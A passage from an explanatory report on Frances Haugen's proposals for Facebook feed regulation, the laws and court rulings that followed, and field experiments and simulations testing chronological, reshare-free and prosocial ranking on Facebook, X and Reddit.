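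### Data, risk assessments and children

Haugen wanted Facebook to publish a tenth of all public posts seen by more than 1,000 people, with details of how each had spread. It would list its safety classifiers, the languages they covered and how often they failed, with sample posts at different scores. It would release its internal research after a year or 18 months. It would also release the code behind any statistic it published, so outsiders could check its assumptions.

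Facebook usually objects on privacy grounds. Haugen answered that it could remove names, or publish data about posts without the posts themselves, and that something 100,000 people have seen is hardly private. The difficult case is a large private group on a sensitive subject. She thought someone who had not yet come out as gay was in more danger from believing such a group was safe than from disclosure rules. A stranger among 25,000 members could expose that person, but publishing the person's post would show it to many more strangers.

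She also wanted regulators to require risk assessments and set minimum standards for them, because she expected Facebook to submit poor ones otherwise. The company would have to report on the worst-affected clusters of users as well as the average, and say how it would fix each problem. The regulator would also collect complaints from the public, so that Facebook could not leave out a harm by failing to study it. She opposed splitting Facebook from Instagram, because both companies would keep the same kind of ranking and Facebook might have less money for safety.

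Some of the harms she described would remain however the feed was ordered. She told senators that Instagram was worse for teenagers than TikTok or Snapchat because it is about bodies and comparing lifestyles, and that hiding the number of likes helped little while comments remained. She doubted that anyone could make Instagram safe for a 14-year-old, and favoured raising the minimum age to 16 or 18.

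By 2024 she was focused on a legal duty of care, like the one that makes manufacturers responsible for the safety of a child's car seat. She told Vermont legislators that lost sleep may be the most serious danger social media poses to children. She also said that Meta had introduced most of its effective child safety features within a couple of weeks in the summer of 2021, because of Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code. The timing suggests the code had an effect, but the judgement about which features work best is her own.

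### What has become law

The European Union has gone furthest with its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess their risks, give approved researchers access to data, and offer at least one feed that does not use profiling, meaning predictions based on a user's personal data. That feed need not be chronological, so a platform could comply by ranking posts by their popularity among all users.

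Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over how it offered this choice. Meta's apps had been switching Dutch users back from the feed they had picked, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to let them keep it. According to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026), the group has won twice and spent months checking whether Meta obeyed. The ranked feed is still available to anyone who prefers it, as Haugen feared.

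European regulators and courts are also examining the design itself. Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports a preliminary finding in July 2026 that features of Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive use and break the Act. Meta can contest the finding before any final decision.

In September a Frankfurt court came close to Haugen's idea of liability for ranking. Stan (2026), in *German court rules Meta liable for scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*, reports that the court refused Meta the EU's protection for companies that merely host other people's content. Rijo (2026), in *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*, reports the judges' reasoning that Meta's advertising auction and feed ranking gave it control over that content. Hof (2026), in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, writes that a German court, apparently in the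 same case, named Mastodon and Bluesky as networks that could keep the protection, though it misunderstood how Bluesky's feeds work. The case concerned fraudulent advertisements, so little can be inferred from it about liability for promoting legal but divisive posts.

New York and California both passed laws in 2024 that forbid platforms from giving minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent consents. Because minors get a feed without that personalization by default, these laws address Haugen's worry about choice better than the European option does. New York's law was to take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issued final rules, and she published a draft in September 2025. That month, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand but blocked a provision on displaying likes. As passed, the law requires companies to start checking users' ages in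 January 2027.

Juries have acted faster than Congress. Pascual reports that the New Mexico jury that found against Meta in the spring of 2026 held that the company had misled consumers about safety and put minors at risk. The Los Angeles verdict also went against YouTube. These verdicts penalise the companies for how they designed and described their products, which supports Haugen's case for a duty of care more directly than her case against ranking by engagement. None of these laws or rulings limits reshare depth or requires large groups to check every post, the measures she thought would achieve the most with the fewest drawbacks.

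## What field experiments and simulations found

In the autumn of 2020, when Haugen still worked at Facebook, the company let outside academics alter the feeds of people who had agreed to join a study of the US election. One group got a chronological feed and another got a feed with no reshares. The academics published the results in July 2023. Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) called the chronological feed "just the sort of tweak" that critics like Haugen had pushed for. The researchers did not detect any change in the opinions of people who got the chronological feed, although it greatly changed what they saw.

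### The 2020 election experiments

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that 14.6 million Facebook users saw an invitation at the top of their feeds in August 2020, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed to take part. All were adults living in the United States. The altered feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December, and participants could answer five surveys. Facebook employees helped design the studies. Michael Wagner, an academic who assessed the collaboration, concluded that the company had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence, but he called the studies rigorous.

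Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, report the trial of the chronological feed. In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (2023), the same team reports the trial without reshares. The main results for Facebook, from the research team's summary, the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), and from Iyer, were:

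| Compared with the ordinary feed | Chronological feed | No reshares |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | about 21% less | about 5% less |
| Political content | 15% more | nearly 20% less |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 69% more | 31% less |
| News knowledge | no significant change | lower among participants |
| Affective polarization | no significant change | no significant change |

Affective polarization is dislike of people who support the opposing party. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and taking the gap between the two ratings.

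The chronological feed also reduced uncivil posts on Facebook by 43%, from roughly 32 to 18 in a feed of 1,000 posts, but posts from untrustworthy sources rose from roughly 26 to 44. These results support both Haugen's claim that ranking made the feed nastier and Nick Clegg's claim that it also held some bad material down. On Instagram, uncivil posts did not decrease, and untrustworthy content rose by 22%. The researchers classified sources as untrustworthy based on past reports against them, so the figures for untrustworthy content include harmless posts from those sources.

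Haugen had guessed that people would view 20% less in a chronological feed, which is close to the fall in time spent. Participants with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so Facebook might lose less if every platform had to offer the same kind of feed.

Removing reshares cut political news by more than half. Andrew Guess, who led both trials, said that most of the political news people see on Facebook comes from reshares, and that trustworthy sources are more common among them than untrustworthy ones. This probably explains why participants knew less about the news, though Guess and colleagues were unsure whether the same would hold for all users. Groups filled some of the space that reshares left, and their share of the feed rose by 8 percentage points while the share from friends fell by 10. Haugen would probably not welcome that change.

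These participants had all reshares hidden, including those from close friends, whereas Haugen would block only long chains of reshares. But her limit would also stop other people from passing posts on, so unlike hiding reshares from a few thousand people, it could change what circulates on Facebook.

The team offered several explanations for why attitudes did not change. Three months may have been too short, the United States may be unusual, and participants' friends still had ranked feeds and kept sharing posts from them. Iyer also describes a third trial in the project, which cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, with no measurable effect on eight attitudes. Together, the three trials make it unlikely that changing one adult's feed for a few months around an American election greatly changes that person's politics. They provide much less evidence about the effects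 of the previous ten years of ranked feeds.

### The emergency settings

The ordinary feed changed while the researchers were using it as their control. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election. Using separate data on views of news links, they found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, a period that overlapped with the trial. The trial may therefore have made the ordinary feed look better than it normally was.

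For every 100 posts from untrustworthy sources in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 59. If the emergency settings reduced that number by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them. The ranked feed would still have had fewer such posts than the chronological feed, but the gap would have been roughly half as large. Even this correction may be too large, because the trial began almost six weeks before the drop. The calculation is also rough, since the two teams measured untrustworthy content differently and, as Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge, a surge in election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

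In their original article, Guess and colleagues acknowledged that the results might differ under another ranking system, but they did not report the emergency changes. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, part of a later exchange with two academics from the project, treats the omission as a more fundamental problem of reliability and transparency. If Meta had toned down the ordinary feed during the trial, the two groups were seeing more similar material than the researchers realised, and the trial had less chance of detecting an effect on attitudes.

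The criticism also partly supports Haugen. Meta's changes applied to everyone, and while they were in force, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about a quarter. This is only a before-and-after comparison in an unusual winter, but it is the closest these studies come to testing her proposal to keep the safer settings on permanently.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Research on X, formerly Twitter, does not depend on the company's cooperation in the same way. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues asked about 800 users to judge posts from their engagement-ranked feed and posts they would have seen in time order. The ranked feed contained more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts in the ranked feed, and said these posts made them feel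 worse about the other side. Re-ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see reduced the anger and hostility but tended to show people more posts from their own side. The study supports Haugen's claim that engagement ranking favours angry and divisive posts, though the researchers did not follow users long enough to see whether their views changed.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American X users through the survey company YouGov in the summer of 2023 and paid them to use either the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. The main sample has 4,965 people. Before the trial, 76% of recruits had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore moved some people to the ranked feed, moved others to the chronological one, and kept the rest on the feed they already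 used.

People who switched the algorithm on moved to the right on several questions. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, positively. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they moved by 0.12 standard deviations, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between people. People who switched the algorithm off did not move back. Affective polarization and party allegiance did not change significantly in either direction.

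A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Ranking reduced news organisations' share of posts from 27% to 11% and raised political activists' share from 22% to 27%. It also raised the share of conservative posts more than that of liberal ones.

The researchers think switching the algorithm off did so little because of the accounts people already followed. People who switched it on began to follow more accounts run by conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from everyone a user follows, so those activists would still appear after the user switched back. People who had used the ranked feed for years would presumably have made such choices long before the trial. This would also help to explain the 2020 results on Facebook, and why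 quitting Facebook changed people's politics in some experiments although reordering their feeds did not.

The asymmetry may also arise because people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed differ from those who kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues still found it after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality. A lack of participants does not explain the asymmetry, because about three times as many people started on the ranked feed as on the chronological one.

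If the accounts users followed explain the result, the trial supports Haugen's criticism of ranking more than her remedy, because ranking would have lasting effects and a chronological feed would preserve some of them. But a shift to the right isn't the harm she described. The result may also depend on who owns X and how its algorithm worked in 2023.

### Keeping the algorithm but changing its goal

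A company could also keep ranking posts but stop rewarding hostility. In a trial published in Science in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank the feeds of 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people who saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes felt less negative about their opponents. The change was about 2 degrees on the 100-point thermometer after ten days. The trial shows that a feed's content can affect partisan dislike, but it doesn't establish how long the effect lasts.

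Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these five algorithms to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers. The extension sent the top 30 to 50 posts to the researchers' server, which reordered, removed or added posts before the volunteers saw them. Volunteers did not know which version they had, and a control group kept the platforms' own ranking.

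| Algorithm | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | not significant |
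| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats | not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources of varied politics | −0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers compare this with an average rise of 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over four decades, so the effect would offset about two and a half years of that rise. This comparison makes a small change sound large. Part of the narrowing came from people cooling towards their own party, a less desirable result for an algorithm meant to bring people together.

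The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance, and only three changed significantly: polarization, time spent and users' experiences. The polarization result only just passed the usual threshold, and with ten outcomes tested, one such result could easily be luck. But all five estimates point in the same direction and the size of the effect is close to what Piccardi's team found, so it is probably real. Support for partisan violence, empathy for opponents, well-being and knowledge of the news did not change significantly, even among people who received extra news.

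Facebook users spent 0.37 minutes less per day on the site and Reddit users 0.2 minutes less, but X users spent 0.32 minutes more. Diverse Approval was the exception, reducing time on X. Haugen had argued that Facebook could adopt safer ranking because it would lose little engagement. The losses on Facebook and Reddit were only seconds a day, and the result for X suggests that a platform's existing ranking may not be the best one for keeping people on it.

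Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that people may dislike posts that contradict their preconceptions. The version that ranked toxic posts lower reduced polarization without a significant fall in users' ratings of their experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five. However, the trial could not reliably separate its effect from that of Uprank Bridging alone.

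The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week and completed at least one survey, but the survey before the presidential inauguration in January received only 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that dropouts differed from those who stayed. About 62% of the sample leaned Democratic. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see the ordinary feeds on their phones, which would tend to make the measured effects smaller. All five algorithms relied on language-model classifiers to judge what posts said. These classifiers worked well enough in English in 2024 to produce some effect, but Haugen's concern about languages without good classifiers remains.

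### Simulations of a whole platform

Simulations let researchers change everyone's feed at once, which they can't usually do on a real platform. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg built a small artificial network in which language models played users who posted, reposted and chose whom to follow. Even without a feed optimised for engagement, the users sorted themselves into partisan circles, a few accounts gained most of the influence, and the more extreme voices spread further. The researchers then tried six remedies, including a chronological feed and bridging algorithms. These brought modest improvements at best and made some problems worse.

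If real people behave this way, reposting and following can produce divisive patterns even when ranking contributes little, and Haugen's chronological feed would leave much of the problem in place. But the result depends on whether language models repost and follow as people do. The models were trained on text written partly by people using ranked platforms, so they may have learned those users' habits. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, call checking such artificial societies against real collective behaviour an open challenge.

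Their own model starts from real data. It covers Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022 and divides accounts into "leaders", meaning politicians and news outlets, and the users who retweet them. For each user and leader, the model estimates a month's retweets as

expected retweets = posts the user sees × share of them from that leader × chance the user retweets such a post

If a user sees 200 posts, 10% of them from one politician, and retweets 5% of that politician's posts, the model predicts one retweet. The politician's share of the feed depends on how often the politician posts and how much similar users retweeted the politician in the previous month. The chance of a retweet depends on the user's own past behaviour. Researchers can then change the share, as a new feed would, without changing the user's behaviour.

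Pisani and colleagues simulated a chronological feed by assuming that people would see only leaders they had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often each leader posted. Average engagement fell by 1.5 retweets per user per month, though it rose in about a third of the months. People spread their attention over more leaders. The overlap between leaders' audiences increased in every simulation when all users had the new feed, and in 86% of simulations when only a tenth did. Warning people about manipulation techniques reduced engagement by about as much and left the separation between audiences almost unchanged, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the warnings applied only to untrustworthy sources.

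The team also designed a ranked feed that gave less weight to the most active leaders and more to users with different tastes. It raised engagement by 3.8 retweets per user but produced only about a tenth of the chronological feed's gains in diversity and overlap.

In 54 of 55 months, the model reproduced the real retweets better than repeating the previous month did. The exception was March 2020, when the pandemic reached Italy. This result supports the model's description of ordinary months, but gives less support to its predictions for a feed that nobody in the data was using. The researchers had to infer what people saw from what they retweeted. They also assumed that a chronological feed would not change how many posts people view, although time spent fell by about a fifth in the Facebook trial. Simulated users cannot start retweeting anyone new, and leaders keep posting as they did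 before. Even if the prediction is right, sharing more of an audience would not necessarily make people dislike each other less.

### Haugen's untested claims

None of these trials changed the feed for a whole country and measured the effect on its politics. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's ranking, because less polarized users would share less polarizing posts. That is plausible, but their experiment could not test it. The effects could also be smaller if users left a duller feed for a competitor.

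None of these studies tests Haugen's claim that ranking changes what publishers and parties write. They also mostly report averages, while she was worried about a small, heavily exposed minority. Suppose an algorithm made 4% of users 10 degrees more hostile to the other party and had no effect on anyone else. The average would rise by only 0.4 degrees, well below the 1.5-degree change that Stray and colleagues barely detected with more than 9,000 people. Isolated people who read 2,000 posts a day may also be less likely to join a study, and these samples probably contain far fewer of them than a separate trial would need.

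The Meta trials included only adults, and none of the studies measured effects on young teenagers with eating disorders. Nearly all the participants were American, and the Italian data also come from a rich country. In the United States, where Facebook's safety systems were strongest, its ranked feed showed people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did. Those systems covered only some of Ethiopia's languages, so switching to a chronological feed there would have removed less protection and might have reduced untrustworthy content.
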